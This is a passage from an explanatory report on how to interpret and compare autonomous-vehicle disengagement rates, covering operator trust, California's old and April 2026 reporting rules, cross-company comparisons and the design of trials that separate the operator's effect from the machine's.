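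Dixit and colleagues correlated rates per mile, although Song and colleagues describe the correlation as one between monthly numbers of disengagements. Mileage alone could make monthly numbers correlate, because a company that drives twice as far will collect about twice as many disengagements of both kinds. Using rates removes the simplest version of this problem, but dividing by mileage can also create a correlation. Suppose a company records about ten disengagements of each kind every month, however far it drives. In a month with 100 miles, both rates are about 100 per 1,000 miles, and in a month with 1,000 miles both are about 10. The rates then rise and fall together although neither kind of disengagement has affected the other.

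A bigger problem is that only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both automatic and manual disengagements. Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. Pooling two companies that differ this much can produce a strong correlation even if the two rates are unrelated within each company. For example, over three months one company might have automatic rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and manual rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, while another has automatic rates of 400, 500 and 600 and manual rates of 500, 300 and 500. The correlation is zero within each company but 0.93 when the data are pooled.

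Running totals don't strengthen the case either, because each month's figure includes all the earlier months, so the points are far from independent. Even a correlation within one company would have another possible explanation, since a faulty release or a difficult route would increase both manual and automatic disengagements. A better test would follow individual drivers on unchanged software and compare how often each one intervenes before and after an automatic disengagement.

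Google's manual takeover figures are poor evidence of how much operators trusted the system, because the company reported a takeover only if safety had required it. This rule excluded precautionary takeovers, which should depend most on trust. In simulation, 13 of the 69 reported takeovers would have ended in a collision if the operator had not intervened, and the company classed the other 56 as safety-critical too.

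Dixit and colleagues also reported that drivers' reaction times grew longer as automated miles accumulated, and interpreted this as growing trust. California defined reaction time as the interval between the car's alert and the driver's takeover. For system failures, it averaged 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz. Google drivers faced a disengagement about every 900 miles and Mercedes-Benz drivers about every mile, so if seeing fewer failures made drivers more trusting and therefore slower to react, Google's drivers should have been clearly slower. Other differences between the companies may have hidden the effect, but reaction time seems to be a weak measure of trust.

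*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) covers the reports for 2015 to 2017. According to Song and colleagues, average reaction times in this and two other studies lie between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds, while ordinary car drivers take about 1.13 seconds to brake. Test drivers therefore seem to have stayed ready to act, although braking times usually include the time taken to notice a hazard, and California's measure started only at the alert. Because it started there, the measure also missed the main risk of too much trust, which is that an operator doesn't notice an error the car hasn't announced.

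### Better software or changed supervision

A falling disengagement rate is not proof of a safer vehicle, according to two safety-assurance papers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence research laboratory, point out that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. They say a testing programme must assess and account for this effect. Zhao and colleagues (2020) expect drivers to become less ready to intervene as the software improves, and say drivers may also lose track of what is happening around the car. An operator can therefore be slower to notice a danger and less ready to believe it needs a response.

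Software updates make this worse. Zhao and colleagues note that a long downward trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until failures start to appear. Operators' expectations can lag in the same way, because their trust is highest after a long period of good performance. They may then be unusually slow to suspect a new fault introduced by an update.

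Rates can also fall because the software improves, and Zhao and colleagues expect disengagements to decline as the technology matures. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the lowest rate of any company in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues found a distinct improvement over the first two reporting periods, though not at every company. Nissan's rate fell from 71 to 7 per 1,000 miles, while Delphi's rose from 24 to 54.

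Drivers' growing trust can explain only part of the fall in Google's disengagement rate. Banerjee and colleagues list 341 disengagements over 424,332 miles in the first period, or 0.80 per 1,000 miles. Drivers initiated only 69 of them. If trust had grown so much that drivers never intervened again, the other 272 would still have left a rate of 0.64. The actual rate in the next period was 0.19. At least 73% of the fall must therefore have come from something other than drivers' willingness to take over.

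Better software is the most likely cause, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Easier roads would also reduce disengagements initiated by the car, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company may change the level at which its software raises an alarm. The method is useful when a company reports the two kinds separately, because it gives an upper bound on how much of a fall trust could explain. It works less well for companies whose drivers initiate most disengagements. If drivers initiate 89% of them, as they did across California in 2022, trust alone could in principle cut the total by 89%.

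### Signs that trust has moved

The most direct sign of growing trust is that operators take over with less time left before a possible collision. An analyst should compare similar situations, such as approaches to a stopped vehicle at a similar speed, because an overall average can mislead. Suppose an operator makes ten mild takeovers with 4 seconds to spare and five serious ones with 2 seconds. The average margin is 3.3 seconds. If an update fixes the fault behind eight of the mild ones, the average drops to 2.6 seconds even though the operator's behavior hasn't changed. If margins shrink within the same kind of situation, growing trust is a better explanation, provided fatigue, distraction and new instructions can be ruled out. Margins also vary a lot between takeovers, so a few late ones are weak evidence.

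Crash reports provide some evidence of how late takeovers can be. Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes in which the car had been driving itself, and found that 24% involved a disengagement. In 68% of those, the collision was the next event after the disengagement. These figures can't show whether operators were waiting longer than they used to, and a sample of crashes leaves out every takeover that prevented one. A company could learn more by tracking the margins of all its takeovers over time.

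A sudden jump in the intervention rate can come from lost trust or from worse software. The two should leave different traces:

| What to check | If operators lost trust | If the software got worse |
|---|---|---|
| When the jump starts | When operators see or hear of an incident | When a car receives the new release |
| Which cars it affects | Cars on old and new software | Only cars on the new release |
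| Disengagements initiated by the car | Little change | Often rise too |
| Takeovers that prove necessary in simulation | A smaller share | A larger share |
| Later weeks | Fades after enough uneventful driving | Lasts until a fix |

These expectations may not always hold, and a bad release can produce both patterns at once by causing an incident that frightens the crew. The kind of incident should matter too. In the shelf-robot model, failing at an easy task reduced trust much more than failing at a difficult one, so a car that brakes for no reason on an empty street may unsettle its operators more than one that hesitates at a chaotic junction.

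A release can also shift trust before anyone has driven with it. If operators read in the release notes that the car handles cyclists better, they may wait longer before taking over near cyclists from the first morning. An immediate fall in interventions could then reflect better software or greater trust. An immediate rise is also ambiguous, because some operators grow wary of anything new. It helps to look at interventions in situations that the update didn't affect. If those change on the same day, the operators have probably changed their expectations of the whole car.

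Companies can also ask operators to rate their trust in the system from 0 to 10 at the end of each shift. This takes a few seconds, and participants in the two shelf-robot studies gave such ratings many times in an hour. The analyst should compare each operator's ratings with that operator's earlier ones, because people use the scale differently. Even small changes matter. In the experiment with the ball, the average rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded and 6.6 after it failed. If an operator's ratings climb for a month while simulated replays show the car making as many dangerous errors per mile as before, the operator's trust has grown more than the car's performance justifies.

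## Judge whether rates from different companies, periods and sites can be compared

Two published intervention rates can differ because the safety operators had different instructions, training, fatigue or trust in the system, or because the companies drove in different places or counted different events. An evaluator can rarely correct for all of these differences, but can often work out whether the remaining ones are large enough to reverse the ranking.

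### Split the ratio into four

Suppose that company B's operators intervene four times as often per mile as company A's. That ratio is the product of four others:

*observed ratio = machine ratio × threshold ratio × exposure ratio × reporting ratio*

Each ratio on the right compares B with A in one respect while the other three stay the same. The evaluator wants the machine ratio, which is how many times as often the same operators would take over from B's machine as from A's, on the same roads and under the same counting rule. The threshold ratio is how many times as often B's operators would take over as A's if both crews supervised the same machine. It includes the whole operator effect, including differences in attention and sensitivity. The exposure ratio reflects differences in roads, weather and traffic, and the reporting ratio compares how many events each company would publish from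 an identical log.

The evaluator should first match the definition of a countable event, which is often easy with a good log. If one company counts the driver's routine takeover at the end of a trip and the other doesn't, the evaluator can remove those events from the first company's count. The evaluator should then match exposure, for instance by comparing city miles only with city miles, and after that compare the operators, using the checks on instructions, training, shifts and trust from the earlier sections. If any differences remain, the evaluator should estimate their effect as a range instead of guessing a single value.

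Suppose the definitions and roads in the example match, so the exposure and reporting ratios are both 1. If the operators' thresholds could account for up to a threefold difference in either direction, the machine ratio lies between 4 ÷ 3 and 4 × 3. The table shows how the range widens as less is known.

| What might still differ | Lowest machine ratio | Highest machine ratio | Better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
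| Nothing | 4 | 4 | A |
| Thresholds, up to threefold | 1.3 | 12 | A |
| Thresholds, up to threefold, and exposure, up to twofold | 0.7 | 24 | Unknown |
| Thresholds, up to ninefold | 0.4 | 36 | Unknown |

The order is safe only if the limits, multiplied together, come to less than the observed ratio.

A threefold limit on thresholds is fairly strict. In earlier examples, waiting two seconds longer roughly halved the count, and so did a threshold shift as large as the one that training produced in licence assessors. Together they would make nearly a fourfold difference. An evaluator should therefore use the threefold limit only with evidence that both companies give their operators similar instructions and training. When nothing is known about either crew, a ninefold limit is reasonable because it matches the gap between operators with thresholds of 1.0 and 2.5 in the signal-detection example.

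Multiplying the limits assumes that every difference biases the comparison in the same direction. If the differences were independent, they would partly cancel, and a threefold and a twofold limit would combine to about 3.7 instead of 6. Company A would then still lead narrowly. But a company that wants a low rate can choose easy roads, tolerant operators and a narrow definition all at once, so it is safer to assume the worst case for published figures.

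The machine ratio also depends on the operator. In the signal-detection example, repairing the faulty car lowers the rate from 19.3 to 15.9 interventions per 1,000 miles under a cautious operator with a threshold of 1.0, a machine ratio of 1.2. Under an operator with a threshold of 2.5, the rate falls from 2.1 to 0.6, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio is smaller under cautious operators because most of their interventions are precautionary and would happen with either car. Similar rates from two cautious crews are therefore weak evidence that the machines are equally good.

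### California's disengagement reports

The best-known attempt to compare companies uses the reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required from 2014 until 2026. Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Once a year, companies had to report each vehicle's automated miles by month and list every disengagement with its cause, the type of road and who had initiated it.

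California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Journalists and campaigners used them to compare companies because they had little other data. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot but also the only standardised measure available to the US public.

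A recent example is Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, in which a campaign group set out these figures for the year to November 2025 and criticised Nuro, a company supplying self-driving technology to Uber:

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

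Waymo's cars disengaged 3.2 times as often per mile as Zoox's. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so chance alone means the true ratio could be from about 2 to 5. If operators' thresholds for taking over could also differ threefold in either direction, the ratio due to the driving systems themselves lies between 0.7 and 15, even before allowing for different roads and reporting habits. The table therefore can't show which of the two has the better system. Nuro's rate is 30 times Waymo's. Operators alone can't explain a gap that large, but differences in roads and definitions could account for much of it.

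The group also misread an average when it claimed that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without a takeover. If disengagements occur at random, with an average of one every 646 miles, about a third of 700-mile stretches will have none. Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 is too large to be chance, but a new vehicle, harder streets or stricter instructions to operators could each have contributed.

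A company with few disengagements can rank first by chance. According to VentureBeat, Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles in 2019, or one every 18,050 miles, compared with one every 13,219 miles for Waymo. A year earlier, Baidu's figure was one every 205 miles. With only six disengagements, Baidu's underlying 2019 rate could be anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000 miles, approximately, so Baidu might have been well behind Waymo or far ahead.

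### Why critics objected to the reports

The critics' main complaint was that companies counted different things. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason, and The Robot Report noted that each company decided for itself what a disengagement was. The legal definition allowed these differences because each company had to judge whether safety had "required" a takeover. A driver may brake for a pedestrian in the belief that safety requires it, and an engineer who replays the scene may then find that the car would have stopped anyway. Google left precautionary takeovers out of its reports, while other companies included them.

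Rates from different companies may not count the same kinds of takeovers. Leaked documents showed that Uber's operators took over once every 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) compares this with Waymo's 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles in California, which makes Uber's rate more than 6,000 times as high. But Uber's count covered every kind of takeover, and *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand) reports that it could include drivers taking the car back near the end of a trip. Waymo's filing left out many thousands of disengagements a year that the company considered routine.

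Uber's "critical interventions" are a closer match for Waymo's count. In these cases, the system handed back control or the driver took over to prevent a likely collision. They occurred about once every 196 miles that week, or 5.1 times per 1,000 miles, which is about 26 times Waymo's rate. Matching the definitions therefore removes more than 99% of the apparent gap. Even if the companies' thresholds differed ninefold, Uber's rate would still be about 2.9 times Waymo's. Uber's lower ranking would be in doubt only if its roads were also about three times as demanding, which is possible because many of its miles were in central Pittsburgh.

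Companies also objected to the comparisons. Waymo complained that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system and didn't distinguish it from its competitors. It also objected that most of its driving took place outside California. Yandex, which was developing self-driving cars in Russia, pointed out that safety drivers sometimes take over because they can see that a vehicle blocking the lane isn't going to move. Embark, a truck company, published a voluntary disengagement report for 2018 but declined to publish one for 2019.

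These companies had an interest in discrediting an unflattering measure, but Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, criticised it even though they ranked near the top. Both had also publicised their own figures. In a post quoted by The Robot Report, Cruise said it had averaged one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, a figure that leaves out disengagements that did not have to be reported.

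Aurora, another developer, kept two internal counts that would make comparisons easier. A "reactionary" disengagement occurs when the operator believes an unsafe situation might occur. A "policy" disengagement occurs when the operator takes over ahead of a situation the system can't yet handle. Policy disengagements depend on a written list and the route, so two operators should record nearly the same number. The operator's threshold for taking over mostly affects the reactionary count. If a company publishes only the sum, the figure reflects both the system's limits and the operators' judgment, and readers can't separate them.

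### The rules of April 2026

California has abandoned the measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which took effect immediately. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the main reporting duties for test vehicles began 120 days after the effective date, on 26 August 2026.

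| New report | What counts | Must a test driver act? |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Yes |
| Hard braking | The system cuts speed by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | No |
| Immobilisations | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | No |
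| Miles | Each vehicle's automated miles, reported monthly | No |

The last disengagement reports cover testing up to 30 November 2025, so the public record of takeovers probably has a gap of almost nine months. September 2026 was the first full month under the new rule, and its reports on system failures were due by 15 October. The DMV doesn't seem to have published any rates based on those reports yet.

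California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new data should reflect performance problems instead of operational decisions or "conservative safety practices". This is close to the main argument against comparing raw intervention rates, which is that they make a company with cautious drivers look worse. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, people who commented on the draft suggested counting system failures to avoid "overreporting" of routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

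The DMV's description of the old reporting duty doesn't quite match the old rule, though. The DMV says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but Section 227.50 covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Switching off the system to park at the end of a shift was neither. Whether a precautionary takeover counted was arguable, since it depended on whether the driver's belief or the later analysis decided what safety required. The DMV's description is closer to what companies that reported more broadly filed than to the text of the rule. The old definition was therefore vague as well as broad, and nobody can convert the old data to the new count by removing a fixed share.

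The new rule settles one old dispute, because companies must report a system failure whatever their simulations predict would have happened without the takeover. But it creates others, because each company has to decide whether the driver took over "in response to" a malfunction, and what counts as one. A frozen sensor clearly qualifies, but a car that passes too close to a cyclist may be working as designed. One company might report that takeover as degraded performance while another leaves it out.

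The operator also remains part of the count, because a failure enters it only if the test driver takes over. The signal-detection example gives an idea of how much the change helps. Suppose that the 5 dangerous situations per 1,000 miles are the malfunctions and that the company sorts its takeovers perfectly:

| Threshold *c* | All interventions per 1,000 miles | Takeovers in response to a malfunction |
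|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Dropping the precautionary interventions shrinks the difference between the most cautious and most tolerant operators from ninefold to 2.7-fold. But the operator who misses most of the collisions still gives the car its best figure. A driver who waits two seconds while a fault clears also has nothing to report, although the fault was the same as for a driver who took over.

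The hard-braking count should depend less on operators because the car has to do the braking, though operators can still affect the count by taking over before the car brakes. The count also leaves out streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where many encounters with pedestrians and cyclists happen. Immobilisations concern driverless cars, so no test driver is involved, but the company's remote staff may be able to get a car moving again before anyone has to drive it.

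Companies don't have to identify the operator, the software version or the takeover rule in force in their monthly reports on system failures. The DMV can demand more data, including the car's speed and its distance from other road users for up to 30 seconds before an event. Its staff could then calculate how much time was left before a possible collision at each takeover and see whether one company's drivers wait longer than another's. An outsider who has only the monthly reports can't make that comparison.

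### Comparing periods at one company

Comparing one company's rates over time removes some of the uncertainty, because the definition and the city often stay the same, but the rates can still vary widely. In Uber's leaked figures from early 2017, miles per critical intervention ranged from 50 to 196 within a few weeks. Over roughly the same period, Morris reports, miles per intervention of any kind fell from 0.9 to 0.8, while weekly mileage rose from about 5,000 to just over 20,000.

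Chance is an unlikely explanation. One critical intervention every 50 miles would mean about 100 in a week of 5,000 miles, and one every 196 miles would also mean about 100 in a week of 20,000. Counts of that size, if the events are independent, rarely produce a fourfold difference by accident. Several other explanations remain:

- **Better software.** An update may have fixed some dangerous faults. But the overall rate got slightly worse, so any improvement was limited to serious events.
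- **A bad release.** The 50-mile figure may reflect one faulty version, in which case the later rise was a return to normal.
- **Different roads.** A fleet that quadruples its mileage may well add routes, and extra miles on easier ones would improve the average.
- **New operators.** More driving probably required more people. Novices tend to step in early, which would add mild takeovers and prevent some situations from becoming critical. This fits both trends.
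- **Different labels.** Someone had to decide which interventions were critical.

The labels are especially suspect because critical interventions were a small share of the total. They made up about 1.8% of all interventions when they occurred once every 50 miles, and about 0.4% when they occurred once every 196 miles. If operators or reviewers had reclassified 14 of every 1,000 interventions as non-critical, that alone would have produced the whole improvement. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would need the release dates, the miles on each route, the operators' start dates and a sample of recordings to be regraded by someone who does not know which week each came from.

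Cruise's 2019 figures have a similar problem. The company reported 43 disengagements in the first half of the year, or one every 7,635 miles, and 25 in the second half, or one every 20,110. According to VentureBeat, Cruise credited a combination of upgrades and revamped testing procedures. New procedures could include new instructions to operators, so the 2.6-fold improvement can't be credited to the software alone. Because Cruise reported the two halves separately, readers can at least see when the rate changed.

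Apple's figures changed even more, from about 1.1 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while its mileage fell from 79,745 to 7,544. A roughly hundredfold improvement on a tenth of the driving suggests that Apple changed where it drove or what it counted, though better software may have helped. No range of operator thresholds in this report would explain a jump that large.

### Comparing sites

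Exposure can differ even within one company and one week. In the week of 5 March 2017, according to Anand, Uber's cars in Arizona averaged 0.67 miles per intervention on Scottsdale Road and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University. Scottsdale Road is a straight, multi-lane street that many people would have expected to be easier than the loop. Higher speeds there may have caused more errors or led operators to take over sooner. The cars also averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking on Scottsdale Road, compared with 7 on the loop, so at least part of the difference in intervention rates probably came from the car.

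A company can improve its average just by moving cars between such sites. If Uber had driven only on Scottsdale Road one week and split its miles equally between the two sites the next, miles per intervention would have risen by about a third, from 0.67 to 0.88, with the same software and operators. Publishing each site's rate separately prevents this.

Short runs at one site can also mislead. Uber reported "strong improvement" on the university loop, where its cars had driven 449 miles without a critical intervention. At the fleet's average of one every 196 miles, about 10% of 449-mile runs would have none by chance, so the result is only weak evidence that the cars were doing better there.

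Miles are a crude unit of exposure because one mile can contain far more traffic than another. Aurora reported 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 10.6 in 2019, a slight drop. But the company estimated that its vehicles encountered about three times as many cars and nearly ten times as many pedestrians in a typical mile in 2019 as in 2018. Disengagements therefore fell by about 69% per car encountered and about 91% per pedestrian. Neither figure is obviously the right one, since many disengagements involve neither cars nor pedestrians, and both depend on Aurora's own estimates.

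The evaluator must also check which miles are in the denominator. Aurora's test cars covered 39,729 miles in 2019, but people drove 26,300 of those manually. The 142 disengagements occurred in the remaining 13,429 miles. Dividing by the full distance would give 3.6 per 1,000 miles instead of 10.6. The evaluator should also check for driverless miles, because they have no test driver to intervene. They made up nearly half of the 9 million test miles in California's last reporting year, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

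California's new rules only partly solve the problem of comparing sites. Companies must give the coordinates of each system failure to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres, but they report only each vehicle's total miles, not where it drove them. An outsider can see that one junction had ten failures, but can't tell whether the cars passed through it a hundred times or ten thousand.

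### Paid test drivers, independent testers and owners

Intervention rates for the same kind of system can come from people who take over for very different reasons. Paid test drivers follow a company's rule, while independent testers set their own. Tesla told some of its test drivers to wait until a collision was close, according to accounts of Project Rodeo. In 2024, the independent firm AMCI Testing had to intervene more than 75 times in about 1,000 miles with Tesla's driver-assistance system, or about once every 13 miles.

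A crew with a later takeover rule would have recorded fewer interventions on the same drive. If waiting two more seconds removes about half of them, as in the earlier example, AMCI's 75 would fall to about 39, or one every 26 miles. Testers who want to find a system's limits may also choose demanding roads, so their rate doesn't predict how often an ordinary owner would intervene.

A rough figure can still support a conclusion if the gap is wide enough. Waymo's 2025 figure of 19,234 miles per disengagement is about 1,400 times the 13 miles AMCI found for Tesla. Waymo would still lead if thresholds differed ninefold and exposure and reporting each differed tenfold, because those differences multiply to 900. The size of the lead is unknown, though, and Tesla has released newer software since AMCI's test.

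Owners have no takeover rule beyond the manufacturer's warnings. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of FSD Beta, an early version of its system for city streets. Many took over because they expected the car to fail or saw it do something dangerous, such as steering towards a neighbouring vehicle. But they also gave reasons that a paid test driver would seldom have:

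- **Embarrassment.** One driver switched off the system near a woman with a dog. The driver didn't expect the car to hit them but feared it would make a foolish-looking turn.
- **Hurry.** Several found the car too cautious or too law-abiding when they were running late.
- **Passengers and other drivers.** Some took over because a passenger was uncomfortable or because they didn't want to annoy the people behind.
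- **Pleasure.** Some wanted to drive a winding road themselves.

Some owners also took over because the car didn't drive as they would, even when they thought it would probably have handled the situation. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some takeovers may have been unnecessary. Owners therefore take over partly to avoid awkwardness, so the same car could have a higher intervention rate with a passenger on board.

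The interviews can't show how common each reason for taking over is, because the researchers recorded which reasons people mentioned but didn't count their takeovers. They also recruited participants through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men. The participants were probably keener on the technology than the average owner, and perhaps more forgiving of its mistakes.

Owners also choose when to use the system. Some switched it off in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads or when they were tired and didn't want to supervise it. A paid operator usually has to keep testing in those conditions, so owners' miles may be easier than a test fleet's. This could offset some of the extra takeovers owners make out of embarrassment or hurry.

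That choice can hide a bad release. One owner tried each update on the same stretches of road and, if it did badly several times, stopped using the system there until the next update. Others stopped using a poor release altogether. The system then drives fewer miles, mostly in places where it still works, so its intervention rate may hardly change. An analyst who relies on owners' data should check how many miles they drove with the system on as well as how often they took over, because a drop in use may be the clearer sign of a bad update.

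## Design a trial that separates the operator from the machine

The ranges in the previous section were wide because outsiders can't measure the operators behind a published rate. A team that runs its own trial can arrange the driving so that most differences between operators cancel, then measure what remains, neither of which it can do just by driving further.

### Why more miles don't help

Suppose a company tests two equally good software versions with separate crews of four operators. Operators' intervention rates tend to differ by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so analysts usually work with the natural logarithms of the rates. If these log rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, an operator one standard deviation above the average intervenes *e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as often as a typical colleague in the same car.

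The log of the ratio between the two crews' rates has a standard error of

*0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.35*

In 95% of such trials, the log ratio falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the ratio itself falls between about 0.5 and 2. Two equally good versions can therefore appear to differ by a factor of two. More driving won't narrow the range, because the calculation already assumes unlimited miles. Adding operators would narrow it slowly. The company would need about 12 per crew to bring the upper limit down to 1.5, and about 39 to reach 1.25. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation between operators (0.5 on the log scale) from the same eight people, the range widens to about 0.42 to 2.4.

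The 0.5 is assumed but plausible. Three people supervised the mug-hanging robot for Ai and colleagues, and the logarithm of the share of time under human control at the start had a standard deviation of 0.44 across them, though three people give only a rough estimate.

That study also doesn't separate the operator's effect from the machine's. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen by 10% to 42%, but each person's robot had a separate training history, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the person with the largest fall trained a better robot or became more tolerant. To find out, the researchers could have had each person supervise the robots the other two had trained.

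### 1. Write one takeover rule and freeze it

Every operator needs the same takeover rule, worded in terms of something visible or measurable. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives similar advice for judging whether a robot has succeeded at a task. It recommends that the person who designs a behaviour write the criteria and someone else do the evaluating, because an outsider notices ambiguous wording more easily. An engineer could draft the takeover rule and have a few operators apply it to 20 recorded scenes. The team could then rewrite any clause on which the operators disagree.

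Once the trial starts, the rule, the software and what supervisors tell operators in debriefs all have to stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component or a move to another country as a change in the failure rate, so driving after such a change can't simply be counted as more evidence about the old system.

Writing and testing the rule takes a few days. A bigger drawback is that the team can't improve the rule partway through the trial. If the rule turns out to be dangerous, the team must change it immediately and start a new count. The rule usually fails because informal pressure in debriefs shifts the crew's threshold for taking over, even though the written rule hasn't changed. Checking randomly chosen takeovers against the rule each month should reveal this shift.

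### 2. Rotate operators across versions and sites

Rotation means that every operator supervises every machine, version and site in the trial. To see why it helps, let *a* be a typical operator's log rate with the old version and *b* the effect of the new one. If a particular operator's log rate differs from the typical one by *u*, that person's log rates are

*old version: a + u*

*new version: a + b + u*

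Subtracting one from the other leaves *b*, because the operator's own tendency, *u*, cancels however cautious or tolerant the person is. With unlimited miles, the 0.35 would fall to zero.

This works only if operators treat both versions alike. If an operator is warier of the new version, the difference becomes *b + w*, where *w* is that operator's extra reaction. Averaging over eight operators reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The table also includes random counting error, assuming 100 independent interventions with each version.

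| Design with eight operators | Standard error from operators | Total standard error | 95% range of the ratio for equally good versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate crews of four | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.47 to 2.11 |
| Rotation, all react alike | 0 | 0.14 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| Rotation, *w* has a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.73 to 1.36 |
| Rotation, *w* has a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.64 to 1.56 |

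Even in the last row, rotation is much better than separate crews. But the table assumes that *w* averages zero across operators. If everyone intervenes 30% more often with any version they believe is new, two identical versions will show a ratio of 1.3 no matter how many operators take part.

Operators can also produce different ratios without changing their behaviour. As with the repaired car in the previous section, the same fix lowers a tolerant operator's rate by a larger factor than a cautious operator's. The team should therefore publish each operator's ratio alongside the average.

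Some evidence suggests that people differ more in their general level of behavior than in how they react to a change. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment that varied the share of automated trucks in traffic. Stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions together explained 2–10%. Drivers kept different distances from the vehicle ahead, but the researchers detected no difference in how those distances changed as automated trucks became more common. Rotation works well when operators differ in this way. However, the participants were driving rather than supervising, and the experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences in how they reacted.

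The same drivers became faster and followed more closely over their four drives. A trial that always tested the old version first would credit such practice effects to the new one. The order must therefore vary between operators, as in this schedule for two versions and two sites:

| Operator | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old, city | New, city | New, suburb | Old, suburb |
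| B | New, city | Old, suburb | Old, city | New, suburb |
| C | Old, suburb | New, suburb | New, city | Old, city |
| D | New, suburb | Old, city | Old, suburb | New, city |

Each combination appears once in every column and directly follows each of the others once, so practice and the memory of the previous shift affect all four about equally. Four more operators can repeat the pattern.

Robot teams can switch versions between attempts. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every version on one scene, in random order, before moving to the next. This spreads gradual changes in lighting, wear and operator attention about evenly over the versions. Full rotation may be impractical when many laboratories take part. In *RoboArena* (2025), each evaluator instead compares two versions in one session under closely matched starting conditions, so both have the same evaluator and site.

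Rotation is expensive for car companies because engineers have to maintain an old release while working on its successor. Operators also have to learn both versions. Switching mid-shift could confuse them, so using one version per shift is safer.

Such a trial usually fails because the team can't keep to its schedule, for example when an operator is ill or a new version arrives late. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) illustrates the second problem. It compares five versions of a robot's software over 28 matched scenes and 420 attempts. The team tested three versions in the original sessions and two later on the same saved layouts, but the operator could have changed in the meantime. The team then ran all five together on three additional scenes, which is a sensible but partial remedy.

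### 3. Hide the version where possible

Operators who don't know which version they are supervising can't favour the new one or distrust it because it is new. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), the evaluation software gives each version an alias, shuffles the attempts and sends the next version to the robot, so the operator never chooses which one runs. The versions run in small groups, with breaks between groups to limit fatigue.

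In these robot trials, the operator mostly runs the attempt and records the outcome. The trials show that hiding the version from the operator is practical, but not how much it changes the number of takeovers. The robot's behaviour may still reveal the version, so *The Gaussian Is Enough* goes too far in claiming that this design eliminates operator bias. If one release brakes late and the other hesitates at junctions, an attentive operator will recognise them within an hour, even if they are given new aliases every shift.

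A simple test is to ask operators at the end of each shift which version they think they had. If they guess at random, they will be right in 15 or more of 20 shifts only about 2% of the time. A result like that means operators could tell the versions apart, and some of the difference in interventions may come from their expectations.

Somebody outside the crew has to load the software and keep the record of which alias refers to which version. On public roads, operators must know about dangerous faults. The company can give them one list of the known faults in both versions, without saying which version has which fault. This makes the trial somewhat less realistic, because operators will watch for faults that the car they are supervising doesn't have.

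More often, though, operators learn which release they are testing from a version number on the screen, a conversation at lunch or an engineer who rides along. Engineers also shouldn't supervise their own release. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* recommends separating evaluators from the people who demonstrate tasks to the robot, because people learn through close familiarity how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

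### 4. Measure thresholds with clips or staged hazards

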